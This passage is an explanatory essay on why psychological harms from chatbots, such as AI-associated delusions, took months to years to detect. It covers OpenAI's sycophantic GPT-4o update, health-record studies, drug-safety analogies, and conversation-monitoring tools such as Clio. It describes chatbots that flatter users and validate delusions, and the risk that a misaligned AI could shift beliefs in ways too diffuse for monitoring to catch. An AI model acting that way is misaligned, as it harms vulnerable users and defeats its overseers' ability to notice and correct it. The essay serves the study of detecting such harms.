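# What the slow detection of chatbot psychological harms implies about noticing diffuse influence by more capable AI

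## What went unnoticed, and for how long?

A chatbot is a program that answers messages in fluent language for as long as the user wants to keep talking. ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched on 30 November 2022, had about 800 million weekly users by late 2025. For a small share of them, long conversations with it went badly wrong. The New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died.

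Many of the reported cases involve delusions, which are false beliefs that contrary evidence does not shift. Users became convinced that they had made a historic discovery, that spirits were reaching them through the software, or that they lived in a simulation. The usual label is "AI psychosis", which *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) applies to cases that combine intensive chatbot use with delusional thinking. Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, thinks "AI-associated delusions" is more neutral, according to *Cercetătorii trag un semnal de alarmă*, a Romanian news report from Știrile ProTV. Many researchers doubt that a chatbot can produce delusions in someone who was not already vulnerable, and they have not found evidence linking chatbots to other symptoms of psychosis, such as hallucinations.

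Emotional dependence is a separate harm, though the same person can suffer both. The user comes to rely on the chatbot as a friend or partner, often for hours a day, and feels its loss when the company changes or withdraws it. Vasiliu (2026), in *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, reviews early evidence that attachment and instant reinforcement contribute to compulsive use in vulnerable people, but does not propose a formal diagnosis.

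Most explanations of both harms give a central role to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) proposes a mechanism in which the model mirrors the user's wording, generates material tailored to that user, and validates ideas without testing them against reality. A user who suggests a strange idea therefore gets it back in familiar language, elaborated and endorsed, and can bring a stronger version to the next exchange. The paper presents this as a framework for research, and its hypotheses still need testing.

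These are cases of diffuse harm, which is spread over many people and occasions, so no single observer sees more than a small part of it. A wife sees her husband change, and a psychiatrist sees perhaps one or two such patients. The detection lag is the time from when a harm begins to when people able to act on it recognise it as a pattern. For chatbot delusions, it was somewhere between weeks and years.

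That range matters because more capable AI could shift what many people believe, value or do by amounts too small for any of them to complain about. Such diffuse influence could arise without anyone intending it, or it could come from a misaligned AI system, one that pursues ends its developers and users did not intend. If people were slow to notice a harm that put some users in hospital, they might be even slower to notice one that leaves nobody visibly ill. The strength of that inference depends first on how slow they were.

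### The dates

- 2020. OpenAI's language model powers Replika, an app for creating AI companions, and some Replika users say they need their companions to manage depression or suicidal feelings. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tests the model with questions about eating disorders and suicide and sometimes gets detailed, disturbing guidance.
- December 2021 and March 2023. Two isolated cases. A man who had confided in a Replika companion breaks into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, and Belgian newspapers report the suicide of a man who had spent weeks talking to a different chatbot.
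- August 2023. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a Danish psychiatrist, publishes an editorial in the journal *Schizophrenia Bulletin* warning that chatbots could trigger delusions in people prone to them.
- May 2024. OpenAI releases GPT-4o, which becomes ChatGPT's default model. That autumn the company runs its first study of users' emotional attachment, with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).
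- March 2025. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders there receive a run of puzzling emails from people who feel that ChatGPT understands them as no human has and is revealing the mysteries of the universe to them.
- 24 to 28 April 2025. OpenAI releases a conspicuously sycophantic update to GPT-4o and begins to withdraw it.
- Late April and early May 2025. A Reddit thread collects accounts of ChatGPT-related delusions, and a *Rolling Stone* article takes the subject to a wide public.
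- August 2025. OpenAI replaces GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which validates users less and pushes back against delusional ideas.
- 27 October 2025. OpenAI publishes its first estimates of how many users show possible signs of psychosis, mania or heightened attachment.
- 20 November 2025. Researchers in Aarhus, Denmark, post the first systematic search of health records for the problem. The journal version follows in February 2026.
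- 7 October 2026. A team at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee publishes a similar study of a large American hospital system.

Sources date Østergaard's editorial differently, which slightly changes the estimate of how long the harms went unnoticed. Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots* gives August 2023, while the encyclopedia entry *Chatbot psychosis* uses the November date of the printed issue. When he wrote, there were no verified cases. PsyPost's *ChatGPT psychosis* recounts scenarios he invented to illustrate the risk, including a user who believes a foreign intelligence agency is spying on him through the chatbot and another who has devised a planet-saving climate plan with its help. He was extrapolating from his knowledge of psychosis and his own experiments with the software. A later editorial, *Chatbots and delusions*, describes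 the 2023 concern as speculation.

### How long is the delay?

The same dates yield very different lags.

| Counting from | Counting to | Time elapsed |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's launch, November 2022 | Wide press coverage, early May 2025 | About 29 months |
| Østergaard's editorial, August 2023 | Wide press coverage, early May 2025 | 20 to 21 months (18 from the November issue) |
| GPT-4o's release, May 2024 | Wide press coverage, early May 2025 | About 12 months |
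| Emails to OpenAI's leaders, March 2025 | Wide press coverage, early May 2025 | Five to nine weeks |
| Emails to OpenAI's leaders, March 2025 | OpenAI's first published estimates, October 2025 | About seven months |
| Emails to OpenAI's leaders, March 2025 | First health-record study, November 2025 | About eight months |

Few of these intervals are strictly detection lags, because few begin when a harm begins. The 18 to 21 months after the editorial are the time between a correct forecast and its public confirmation, and some of that time may have passed before the harm occurred. The seven months after the March emails run from a first signal to a published measurement, but OpenAI had begun to act before it published. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the emails had brought the behaviour to the company's attention. By June, Johannes Heidecke, the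 head of safety systems, was showing colleagues his team's work on protecting vulnerable users. Seven months is therefore an upper bound on how long OpenAI took to recognise a problem, though it is a fair estimate of how long outsiders waited for a measurement.

One reading of these events is that nobody was especially slow. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a series of updates in early 2025 that increased usage and made ChatGPT behave like a confidant. If most of the harm began with those updates, the delay should be measured from then. The emails arrived in March, reporters had the story by early May, and a safer default model was out in August. Recognition would then have taken weeks to months, which is quick for a psychiatric problem that had no name and no diagnostic code. Morrin's experience fits this reading. He and a colleague had seen patients whose delusions a chatbot was confirming,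 but they were unsure whether this was widespread until press reports appeared in April 2025. He credits the press with moving much faster than science could.

The best dated evidence comes from the Vanderbilt records. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) identified 28 patients whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use, and the notes on 24 of them date from after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. Part of that concentration is expected, because the records ran from December 2022 to mid-April 2026 and about 57% of that period fell after the release. An even spread would have put 16 of the 28 cases there. Growth in ChatGPT's user base would push the number up further. So would press coverage, since a clinician who has read about chatbot delusions is more likely to ask about chatbots and record the answer. The updates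 blamed in the shorter reading also came nearly a year after May 2024, and the published breakdown does not separate cases before and after early 2025.

Four of the Vanderbilt cases predate GPT-4o, and Østergaard's correspondence also suggests that cases began before its release. After his 2023 editorial, he began to get emails from users, relatives and journalists describing episodes much like the ones he had imagined. In August 2025 he published a second editorial on the subject, subtitled "From Guesswork to Emerging Cases".

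Both readings are probably right about different things. A trickle of cases seems to have run from 2023 onwards, and few people besides Østergaard were in a position to connect them. A larger wave followed in 2025, and people connected those cases within about two months. Detection took longer while the harm was rare, and that earlier period most resembles diffuse influence. Nobody can say with confidence how many early cases there were. OpenAI held the conversations, but its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and the company did not yet search for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. As late as October 2025, contributors to Psychiatric Times (2025) knew of no systematic monitoring of chatbot harms. Without such monitoring, we can only infer when the harm began, and any lag measured from that date is also an inference.

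### What the health records add

A pattern might also have been visible in doctors' notes. Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard (2025), in *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use*, searched the files of all 53,974 patients who had contact with the psychiatric services of one Danish region between September 2022 and 12 June 2025. They looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty misspellings of the two. Of more than 10 million notes, 181 contained a match, and these came from the files of 126 patients. Two assessors read all 181 and judged the notes of 38 patients compatible with a harmful effect of chatbot use. The most common possible harms were delusions (11 patients), suicidality or self-harm (six) and eating disorders (five). Another 32 patients had used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, for companionship or to learn about their condition.

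All but about the last six weeks of that period came before the wide press coverage, so at least some of the evidence was probably in the files before anyone had a reason to search for it. Matches became more frequent over time, but more patients were also using chatbots.

*AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (Psychiatric News, 2026) reports that clinicians at Vanderbilt searched patient records after noticing more patients arriving with AI-related delusions. Bergson and colleagues started with 215,712 people who had received mental health care, kept those with a diagnosed psychotic disorder and an AI-related keyword in their notes, and read the remaining records. That left 73 patients. For 17 of them, the chatbot use was neutral, such as looking up recipes. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use. The other 28, or 0.013% of the original 215,712,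 made up the "AI psychosis" group.

The Danish figure for delusions alone is 0.020%, which is close, given how much the two searches differed. Neither percentage is a good estimate of how common the problem is. The Danish clinicians did not routinely ask patients about chatbots, and Olsen and colleagues warn against reading their counts as an incidence rate. Bergson and colleagues say that their figure converges with OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but their figure covers psychiatric patients over more than three years and OpenAI's covers all users in a single week, so we can conclude little from the agreement.

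The counts do show how thin the evidence looks from inside a clinic. Twenty-eight patients in 40 months is about one every six weeks, spread across all the staff of a large medical centre. John Torous, a psychiatrist at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, read about AI psychosis in the news and expected a wave of patients. In Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026), he says it never came, and that emergency departments and outpatient clinics look very different from the press accounts. His observation is compatible with the Vanderbilt numbers, because at that rate many psychiatrists would see no such patient in a year.

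Whether the chatbot caused the illness in any given case is in dispute. Attribution means establishing that the AI system caused a harm that would not have happened anyway, and neither record study achieves it. Olsen and colleagues point out that nobody knows how their patients would have fared without a chatbot. Psychosis often begins in early adulthood, among people who now use chatbots routinely, so some overlap would occur even if chatbots had no effect. The pattern is also older than chatbots. In different decades, patients have believed that radio, television or online platforms were sending them targeted messages. The commentary *AI psychosis is not a new threat* places chatbots in that sequence, but grants that a fluent program that answers back can seem more authoritative and personal than a broadcast.

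Bergson and colleagues sorted their 28 cases by the part the chatbot had played. In 18 it was an "amplifier", which worsened existing symptoms by validating distorted ideas. In six it was the object of the delusion. In only three was it a "catalyst" that brought on new symptoms in a previously healthy person, and one case fitted no category. Yet 17 of the 28 patients were in their first psychotic episode, a much higher proportion than in either comparison group. Both results would make sense if the illness was usually under way, but undiagnosed, when the chatbot began to make it worse. Julia Sheffield, one of the investigators, suggested to Psychiatric News that people in this early phase are hungry for an explanation of what is happening to them. Causation could also run the other way, with the onset of illness driving people to the chatbot. The raters worked from clinicians' notes, without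 chat logs, and used a scale that nobody has validated clinically.

*You're Not Crazy* (2025), by Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, describes a new-onset case, so it remains unclear whether chatbots can cause psychosis or only amplify existing illness. The answer affects the length of the lag less than it might seem, because amplifying an illness is still a harm, and developers could have reduced it had they known of it. But doubt about causation also delays detection, since a clinician who sees a single chatbot user with psychosis has no strong grounds for linking the two.

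### The update that OpenAI withdrew in four days

OpenAI detected one problem in the middle of this timeline within days. It began rolling out an update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday the company had concluded that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation. On Monday 28 April, four days after the rollout began, it started a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

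OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong. After initial training, a model like GPT-4o goes through reinforcement learning, in which it writes responses, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users tend to reward agreement, and OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately.

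The update then went through several checks. Offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared test questions without real users, generally looked good. None of the evaluations used to decide on deployment measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged it and Anthropic, a competitor, had built a test for it in 2022. Safety evaluations focused mostly on malicious users. In the A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small group of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. The group liked the new version. They were also more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. If flattery makes people press thumbs-up and return the next day, an A/B test that scores approval and return visits will rank the more flattering model higher, which is worse than failing to detect the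 flattery.

Staff who tried the model by hand came closest to catching the problem, though accounts differ on how close. OpenAI says that some expert testers found the behaviour "slightly off" but that hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Either way, managers relied on favourable numbers over a few people's impressions. OpenAI has since called this the wrong decision and promised to treat behaviour problems of this kind as grounds for blocking a launch.

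OpenAI corrected the fault quickly after the release because it was easy to notice. Every user got the new version within a day or so and could compare it with the one they had been using that week. The flattery was also absurd enough to share. When one person asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. The most vocal users were posting their conversations, so OpenAI did not need to search private ones.

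The version that OpenAI restored dated from late March, and it was sycophantic too. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and the March version was one of them. OpenAI's post describes its responses as more balanced, which was true compared with the version it replaced. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company did not go back further because it did not want to lose the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Users therefore returned to a milder form of sycophancy, and few of them complained about it in public. GPT-5 did not replace GPT-4o as the default until August, more than three months later. Neither OpenAI's post nor the Times investigation compares how many users came to harm under each version, so it is unknown how much harm the milder sycophancy caused.

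## Why is harm spread across private conversations hard to see?

To notice a harm, people have to observe a case, connect it with other cases, and attribute the pattern to the AI. Different people can take these steps, and one step can succeed while the next fails. The relatives who wrote to Østergaard had each observed a case but knew of no others. The Danish and American record studies connected dozens of cases but could not attribute them to the AI. Chatbots make each step harder than with older media, because the conversations are private and the model writes each reply for a single reader.

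### What a private conversation removes

Privacy makes harm harder to observe because it removes bystanders. When a preacher or a television channel influences someone, other people hear the same words and can object to them. Usually only the user sees a chatbot conversation, and the user is badly placed to report a problem. A user with a delusion does not regard it as false, and one whose political opinion has moved slightly will probably think the arguments were good. Relatives do not see the conversation, and although they may notice a change in behaviour, they cannot see a small change of opinion.

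Personalisation makes cases of harm harder to connect because users don't read the same text. If a newspaper prints a false story, every reader sees the same sentences, so a single sceptic can quote the error and anyone can check it. Two people harmed by a chatbot may have transcripts without a sentence in common, one about a mathematical discovery and the other about spirits. The similarity is in how the model responded to them, and a reader would have to compare several transcripts to see it. Psychiatric Times' *Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers* (2025) had to draw its cases from academic databases, news media and technology journalism, and called the result "necessarily anecdotal". The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 was an exception, because users could recognise the same behaviour in one another's posts.

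Attributing harm to a chatbot requires comparing its users with similar people who did not use it, and such people are hard to find. People choose whether to use chatbots, and those who are becoming ill may choose differently from those who are well. A prescription leaves a record of the date and dose, but a psychiatrist has no equivalent record of a patient's chatbot use. The developer may also have changed the model without changing its name. As chatbots spread, non-users become fewer and less typical. Non-users also talk to users and read text that chatbots wrote, so even they have some exposure.

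### Illustration: a 5% rise in psychosis

How much a missing comparison group matters depends on the base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs without the suspected cause. For psychosis, the best single figure is 26.6 new cases per 100,000 people a year, from *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17* (Jongsma, Turner and colleagues, 2019), which pooled studies of first episodes in people aged 18 to 64.

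Suppose chatbots raised this rate by 5%, a figure invented for illustration. Applying the rate to people of all ages is a simplification, but it doesn't affect the conclusion. If cases occur independently, the yearly count varies by chance with a standard deviation of about the square root of the expected count. The count falls within one standard deviation of the expected count in roughly two years out of three.

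| Illustrative figures for one year | City of 1 million | Country of 340 million |
|---|---|---|
| Expected first episodes | 266 | 90,400 |
| Standard deviation from chance alone | 16 | 301 |
| Extra cases from a 5% rise | 13 | 4,520 |
| Extra cases, in standard deviations | 0.8 | 15 |

The rise is hard to see in the city because thirteen extra patients are only about one a month, spread across all its clinics, and a total of 279 would be unremarkable in a year when nothing had changed. A larger population makes the rise easier to detect, since the excess grows in proportion to the population but chance variation grows only with its square root. A 5% rise reaches two standard deviations, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously, in a population of about six million. In the country of 340 million, chance can't plausibly explain the excess.

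A larger population does not rule out other explanations, however, because the count depends heavily on how cases are counted. Jongsma and colleagues found that studies using population registers, which cover a whole health system, reported rates of non-affective psychosis (the group that includes schizophrenia) almost ten times as high as studies that counted patients on first contact with a service. That ratio is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 2.7 to 32, but even the lower end is far larger than a 5% change. The overall rate of 26.6 has an interval of 22.0 to 31.7, or about 18% either side. If a country opened new clinics for early psychosis, or its doctors began to diagnose more readily, the yearly count could easily rise by 5% with no change in how many people fell ill.

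Better measurement is possible but slow. *Treated Incidence of Psychotic Disorders in the Multinational EU-GEI Study* used comparable methods in 17 areas of six countries and identified 2,774 people with a first episode between May 2010 and April 2015. A 5% excess in that total would be 139 cases, or about 2.6 standard deviations. After five years of coordinated work, researchers would barely have detected it, even if they had known exactly how many cases to expect. They would not have known, because the previous international study of this kind dated from the 1980s.

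### Illustration: a one-point shift in opinion

Diffuse influence can matter without sending anyone to a doctor. Suppose chatbots raise the share of people who hold some opinion from 50% to 51%. That could decide a close referendum, though hardly anyone would know a person whose mind had changed.

To detect the shift, we would compare people who had been exposed to the influence with people who had not. *All about sample-size calculations for A/B testing* (2023) gives a standard rule of thumb for how many people this takes:

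n = 16σ² / δ²

Here n is the number of people needed in each group, σ² is the variance within a group (how much individuals differ from one another), and δ is the difference between the two group averages that we want to detect. For a yes-or-no opinion, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the share of people who hold it. This is highest when p is 0.5, where it equals 0.25. A one-point shift makes δ equal to 0.01, so δ² is 0.0001. The rule therefore gives 16 × 0.25 / 0.0001, which is 40,000 people per group, or 80,000 altogether.

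The 16 is based on a 5% risk of reporting a shift when there is none and an 80% chance of detecting a shift of size δ when there is one. These rates correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 on the normal distribution. The full formula multiplies the variance by 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², which is about 15.7 and is rounded up to 16.

Small shifts are hard to detect because the required sample grows with the inverse square of the effect, as *Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation and Measurement* (2024) points out. Detecting a shift of half a percentage point takes 160,000 people per group, and a tenth of a point takes 4 million. The smallest difference that two ordinary opinion polls of 1,000 respondents each can reliably detect is about six points, so a pollster could miss a shift several times larger than the one in this example.

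A developer with 800 million weekly users would need only 1% of them to test for a difference of a tenth of a point. But the rule assumes two groups that differ only in their exposure, and surveying more people does not make up for a missing comparison group. Suppose a company surveys 10 million users and finds that support for some policy has risen from 50% to 51% since a new model came out. The sampling error is tiny, so opinion among users has changed. But the survey cannot separate the model's effect from that of the news, the economy or an election campaign, and surveying another 10 million users would only measure the same combined effect more precisely. Comparing users with non-users would not isolate the model's effect either, because the two groups probably held different opinions to begin with. The developer could create a proper comparison by randomly withholding the new model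 from some users, but outsiders cannot.

Even with a comparison group, researchers have to guess which opinion to ask about. A researcher who tests 100 unrelated opinions at the 5% level should expect about five false alarms. With a threshold strict enough to keep the overall risk of a false alarm near 5%, detecting a one-point shift takes about 93,000 people per group instead of 40,000. Personalisation makes detection harder still, because the rule concerns averages. If a chatbot tends to strengthen whatever each user already thinks, it may push half of them two points one way and half two points the other. The average would then stay the same, so comparing averages would miss the effect however large the sample.

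### Thalidomide and Vioxx

Doctors have sometimes recognised a new harm from a handful of cases, without a large study. Whether they can depends mainly on what the harm looks like, as two drug disasters show.

Thalidomide was a sedative that doctors also gave to pregnant women for morning sickness. It was sold from 1957 and withdrawn in late November 1961, though some countries withdrew it only in 1962 (*Thalidomide upper limb embryopathy*). More than 10,000 children were born with severe malformations (Vargesson, 2015, *Thalidomide-induced teratogenesis*). The most recognisable was phocomelia, in which the long bones of a limb are short or missing and the hand may grow almost directly from the shoulder. Until 1960, phocomelia was one of the rarest birth defects, according to Time's report on the later criminal trial.

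Two doctors independently identified the cause in 1961, Widukind Lenz in Hamburg and William McBride in Sydney. McBride's letter to *The Lancet*, *Thalidomide and Congenital Abnormalities* (1961), is only a few sentences long. He wrote that about 1.5% of babies have congenital abnormalities, but that he was seeing multiple severe ones in almost 20% of babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide. He asked whether other readers had seen the same. When the difference is that large, very few cases are enough to raise suspicion. Suppose a doctor delivers 15 exposed babies and three have severe abnormalities. At the usual rate of 1.5%, only about one in 750 such groups would have three or more by chance. But thousands of doctors deliver babies, so a few will see a cluster like this by bad luck, and McBride therefore had good reason to ask what other doctors had seen.

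Lenz found that 41 of 46 mothers of babies with phocomelia had taken a thalidomide preparation in early pregnancy, according to Sydney University Press. In the same account, East Germany served as an accidental comparison group because it had no affected babies, while West Germany had thousands. Lenz still had to establish exposure family by family. One father he telephoned was not sure whether his wife had taken the drug, according to Scientific American's *Medical Sleuthing Identified the Dangers of Thalidomide*.

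The painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) caused heart attacks, and a heart attack caused by a drug looks like any other. Merck sold Vioxx from May 1999 until it withdrew the drug worldwide on 30 September 2004, according to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) page *Vioxx (rofecoxib) Questions and Answers* (2004). David Graham, an FDA drug-safety official, later told a hearing that a man aged 65 to 74 has a one-in-50 chance of a heart attack in any given year, HealthDay (2005) reported. A doctor with 100 such patients would therefore expect two heart attacks a year. If all 100 took a drug that raised the risk by half, the doctor would expect three, and nobody could tell that one of them was extra. By the sample-size rule, detecting that difference would require following about 3,900 users and 3,900 comparable non-users for a year.

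Merck's spokesman made the same point in the company's defence. A news summary from PNHP, an American doctors' organisation, quotes him as saying that nobody could conclude Vioxx had caused a heart attack in a person taking it, because heart attacks also occur in the general population. He was right about any individual patient, but his argument would apply equally to a drug that had caused 100,000 heart attacks.

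A clinical trial called VIGOR did produce a warning in 2000. It randomly assigned 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis to rofecoxib (Vioxx) or an older painkiller, naproxen. Heart attacks occurred in 0.5% of the rofecoxib group and 0.1% of the naproxen group. But the trial had no placebo group, as *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* notes, so the investigators could suggest that naproxen protected the heart and rofecoxib had no effect on it. For that to explain the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent four out of five heart attacks. The question stayed open until a later trial, APPROVe, compared rofecoxib with a placebo and found more heart attacks and strokes after 18 months of treatment. This finding led to Vioxx's withdrawal, although APPROVe was designed to test whether the drug prevented growths in the bowel.

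A company that tests a new chatbot version against the previous one could repeat VIGOR's mistake, because a fault that both versions share will not show up as a difference. OpenAI compared its April 2025 update with a predecessor that was also sycophantic, so the test could at most have measured the additional sycophancy.

Graham's earlier Senate statement, *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*, estimates that Vioxx caused between 88,000 and 139,000 excess heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States. The Los Angeles Times (2004) reported that his superior at the FDA disputed the figures at the same hearing. If they are even roughly right, Vioxx's less visible harm affected about ten times as many people as thalidomide did. Graham compared the toll to two to four airliners crashing every week for five years. Crashes at that rate would have led to an immediate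 investigation, yet he said FDA managers saw no outstanding safety problem with Vioxx six weeks before Merck withdrew it.

Thalidomide stayed on sale for about four years and rofecoxib for a little over five. Vargesson notes that earlier reports of birth defects either were not linked to thalidomide or were met with denials that the drug was responsible. Even a distinctive harm can therefore go unrecognised for years. The drugs differed more in the evidence needed to recognise their harms. A few attentive doctors were enough for thalidomide, whereas rofecoxib took a placebo-controlled trial.

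Chatbot delusions fall between these cases. Psychosis has many causes, but a patient who believes that a spirit is speaking through ChatGPT mentions the suspected cause when describing the symptom, which helps a doctor make the connection. A slight rise in loneliness or a small drift in political opinion would resemble the rofecoxib case, and would be even harder to study, because hospitals at least keep records of heart attacks. Chatbot delusions were therefore slow to be detected even though they are comparatively recognisable, and we should expect diffuse influence to take longer to detect unless someone is measuring it deliberately.

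### Do more users make a harm easier to find?

One objection is that chatbots' large user bases make their harms easier to notice than those of a niche product. A harm that affects one user in 100,000 produces one case among 100,000 users but 8,000 among 800 million, and some of those 8,000 should reach a doctor who recognises them or a journalist who investigates.

Individual reports do often expose harms from drugs. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, a systematic review of withdrawals between 1953 and 2013, found that case reports formed part of the evidence for 71% of them. The proportion was lower for the period since 2000, at 35%, though that period included few products. The review is good evidence that reports can expose a harm, but its sample contains only harms that somebody found, so it doesn't show how many drugs slightly increase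 the rate of a common illness and remain on sale.

Rofecoxib is a direct test of the objection, because more than 80 million people took it. In *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018) searched the World Health Organization's database of suspected drug reactions, which doctors, patients and manufacturers report voluntarily. The first report of an acute heart attack with rofecoxib as the suspected cause arrived in the last quarter of 2003, more than four years after the launch. The reports crossed the usual statistical threshold for a warning in the last quarter of 2004, after the drug had been withdrawn. Of the 2,422 reports the database eventually held, 93% concerned heart attacks that had happened before the withdrawal, which people reported after the publicity. The search used a narrow set of diagnostic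 terms, so it may have missed earlier reports filed simply as "myocardial infarction", but this would not explain the surge after 2004.

Even a product with millions of users generates few reports of harm if nobody suspects it. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real-World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 90% of serious drug reactions go unreported, and adds that voluntary reporting is especially poor at detecting events that are common even without the drug. If chatbot harms were under-reported at the same rate, the 13 extra cases of psychosis in the city of one million would lead to about one report a year.

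With so many users, some will also develop psychosis by coincidence while using a chatbot. If ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users developed psychosis at the ordinary rate of 26.6 per 100,000 a year, more than 200,000 of them would have a first episode every year even if the software were harmless. That is about 4,000 a week, all among people who had recently talked to a chatbot. A large number of reports could therefore reflect either a large harm or the base rate combined with heavy press coverage.

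Large numbers become much more useful when analysts count every case, whether or not anyone suspects a cause, and compare people who were exposed with people who were not. Patadia and colleagues did this with European health records and found a strong association between rofecoxib and heart attacks in the third quarter of 2000, about four years before voluntary reports showed one. The records for the whole of 2000 contained only 49 heart attacks among rofecoxib users and about 5,600 person-years of use. The early risk estimate was probably too high, because the method did not correct for other differences between users and non-users, and the estimate later fell from 4.5 times the normal level to about twice. Moslemzadeh and colleagues used British records to compare patients' rofecoxib use just before a heart attack, stroke or episode of heart failure with the same patients' use in earlier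 months. This design would have revealed the harm within two years of launch, while comparing patients with matched controls would have taken three.

Watching the total alone can also raise an alarm. Brownstein, Sordo and colleagues (2007), in *The Tell-Tale Heart*, found that the rate of heart-attack admissions at two Boston hospitals was 18.5% higher while rofecoxib was on sale. A running count, set to give about one false alarm every 50 months, would have flagged an increase in January 2000, eight months after the drug's launch. It would not have identified the drug responsible, since a similar painkiller, celecoxib, had arrived only four months before rofecoxib. Much of the evidence against the drugs is the fall in admissions after rofecoxib was withdrawn, which nobody could have observed while it was still on sale.

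All three studies had the benefit of hindsight, because the researchers already knew which drug to examine and which illness to count. Someone monitoring chatbots in 2023 would have had to guess that delusions were worth counting, and someone looking for diffuse influence today would have to choose among thousands of beliefs and habits. Having more users makes a harm easier to find if people can recognise cases and report them, or if someone already counts the outcome and has a comparison group. A user whose opinions have shifted slightly has nothing to report, so another 100 million such users would produce no more complaints. Stored conversations, which the developers hold, are the nearest equivalent to the health records that could have exposed rofecoxib's harms.

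## What can be seen when conversations are examined in bulk?

A language model can read far more of a developer's stored conversations than human staff could, so the developer can look for harms without waiting for complaints. This search can detect a harm only to the extent that it shows up in the transcript.

### How a model reads a million conversations

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that Anthropic built to study how people use Claude. A model writes a short description of each conversation, leaving out private details. Software turns each description into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar descriptions get similar numbers, and uses these to group the descriptions into clusters. A model names and summarises each cluster, and analysts browse the results. To protect privacy in ordinary research, Clio discards any cluster that comes from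 too few accounts. In a test on 19,476 invented conversations, Clio recovered the correct category 94% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so money is not the main obstacle to examining conversations in bulk.

Clusters can reveal a pattern that is invisible in any one conversation. Clio found a large group of accounts asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but together they exposed a spam operation without anyone having to know in advance that it existed. Anthropic removed the accounts.

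The method worked there because the conversations resembled one another. If a model instead slightly favoured one political party whenever it discussed schools, taxes or history homework, Clio would probably sort those conversations by subject, and the bias would be spread thinly across hundreds of clusters. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio cannot prove a behaviour is absent and will miss rare patterns.

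### Measuring disempowerment

For *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues used Clio to search a random sample of 1,499,397 consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 for ones in which Claude might be distorting what users believed, valued or did. Looking for such distortion comes much closer to measuring diffuse influence than counting psychiatric patients does.

Researchers can rarely tell from a transcript what a person truly values, so the team mostly measured disempowerment potential, meaning a conversation's potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. They compare this to the position of a doctor, whose patient depends on them for both treatment and an understanding of the illness. That dependence makes harm possible even if the doctor behaves well.

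A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded conversations that were plainly irrelevant, such as requests to fix computer code, and those in which the user had malicious aims. That left 110,233, or about 7%. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the potential for three kinds of distortion in each of these, from "none" to "severe". Where the potential was at least moderate, Opus also checked for signs that it had been "actualised", for example that the user had acted on a false belief or regretted following Claude's advice. Finally, the team clustered descriptions of the behaviour to study it without reading users' conversations.

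| Kind of distortion | What creates the potential | Severe potential | Actualised cases detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | Claude could lead the user to false beliefs | 0.076% (1 in 1,300) | 0.048% |
| Value judgment | The user hands moral judgments to Claude | 1 in 2,100 | None |
| Action | The user hands over personal, value-laden decisions | 1 in 6,000 | 0.018% |

These percentages are small, but they apply to a very large number of conversations. Sharma and colleagues consider 100 million conversations a day a conservative figure for a large chatbot. At that volume, 0.076% would be about 76,000 conversations with severe reality distortion potential every day. The risk is concentrated in certain topics, with at least moderate potential of some kind in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% for software development. Milder cases are much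 more common overall, and Anthropic estimates that mild potential of each kind occurs in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations.

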